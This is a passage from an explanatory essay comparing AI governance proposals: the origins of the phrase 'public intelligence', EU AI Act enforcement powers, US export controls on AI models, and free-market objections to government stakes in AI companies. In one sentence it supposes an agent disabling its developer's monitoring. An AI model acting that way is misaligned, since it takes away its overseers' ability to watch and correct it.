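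It is easier to defend the narrower claim that no single one of those three proposals does all three of these things: put the university in charge of private records, use cryptography to limit what others can do with them, and try to make the chips open. Clark's more modest claim in the same note, that the plan fits other people's ideas together, is more accurate.

The phrase "public intelligence" also predates the plan. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, titled an essay *Public Intelligence*. He imagined a non-commercial AI that many participants would run together, somewhat as they run the internet, with no single owner. Robert David Steele, a former CIA officer, used the phrase in the subtitle of *The Smart Nation Act* (2006). To Steele, it meant intelligence gathered from openly available sources for the public's benefit.

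Kelly wanted the public to have an AI of its own, so his idea is much closer to public AI than to Isolarii's plan. Isolarii uses the same phrase for a system of permissions that could serve a private model just as well. Clark's list of influences doesn't include Kelly or Steele, and writers could easily have arrived at such a simple phrase independently.

### Laws that act on the models

The European Union regulates AI models directly. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, though losing access to the European market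 would probably hurt it more.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Sanders's bill uses the same threshold to identify which developers would have to give up shares.

These powers cover harms that Isolarii's plan does not address. If an agent disabled its developer's monitoring, the Commission could demand information, evaluate the model and require changes. But regulators have to know what to test for, and a dangerous behaviour may appear only after millions of people have started using the model.

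The Act also covers some inputs. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets companies copy publicly available works for data analysis unless the owner has opted out. Under a computational warrant, the company would need permission first. This would give more power to people who never read the rules, but the company would have much more work to do before starting.

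The United States has no comparable law, but its government can still stop a release through export controls. It first applied them to an AI model in 2026, forcing Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for most of June, according to Tom's Hardware. Export controls let officials act quickly, but they also give officials wide discretion, which makes their decisions hard for companies and the public to predict or challenge.

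### The free-market objection

Free-market critics object to giving officials this much influence over an industry, whatever form it takes. The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, sees a particular danger to competition in Sanders's bill, which would put government representatives with the same goals on the boards of all the large AI companies. American competition law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two rival companies, because the companies might then stop competing. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. If directors at OpenAI and Google were both told to promote safety, both might vote to delay a model without ever speaking to each other. Some supporters of the bill would welcome that delay, but they would be less happy if directors aligned the companies' prices in the same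 way.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would also have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. The bill bars the fund from using its own money to rescue an AI company, but Congress could still arrange a rescue with other federal money, and would have a reason to do so because $7 trillion would be at stake.

Investors might also put less money into new companies if they expected to lose half their stake once annual sales passed $200 million. A founder might keep sales just below that line or start the company abroad. The 5% stake in Altman's proposal would discourage investment far less, but it would still give officials a financial interest in the established companies. David Sherman of io.net, which runs a decentralised cloud network, told Axios that a stake in OpenAI would amount to a government "stamp of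 approval" for one competitor.

Isolarii's plan avoids most of these objections because it works through agreements. Nobody would have to surrender shares, and a company that disliked a university's terms could look for data elsewhere. Supporters of free markets might see the warrant as a useful new kind of property right.

The plan is more vulnerable to complaints about cost and delay, which would hurt start-ups most. Public universities are also state bodies, often with no rival supplier for the records they hold, so they could charge too much or favour companies that officials like. These complaints are strongest for web pages and other material that developers can already use freely, because a permission system would mainly add expense. For hospital records that outsiders can't use at all, the system would allow trades that don't happen now.
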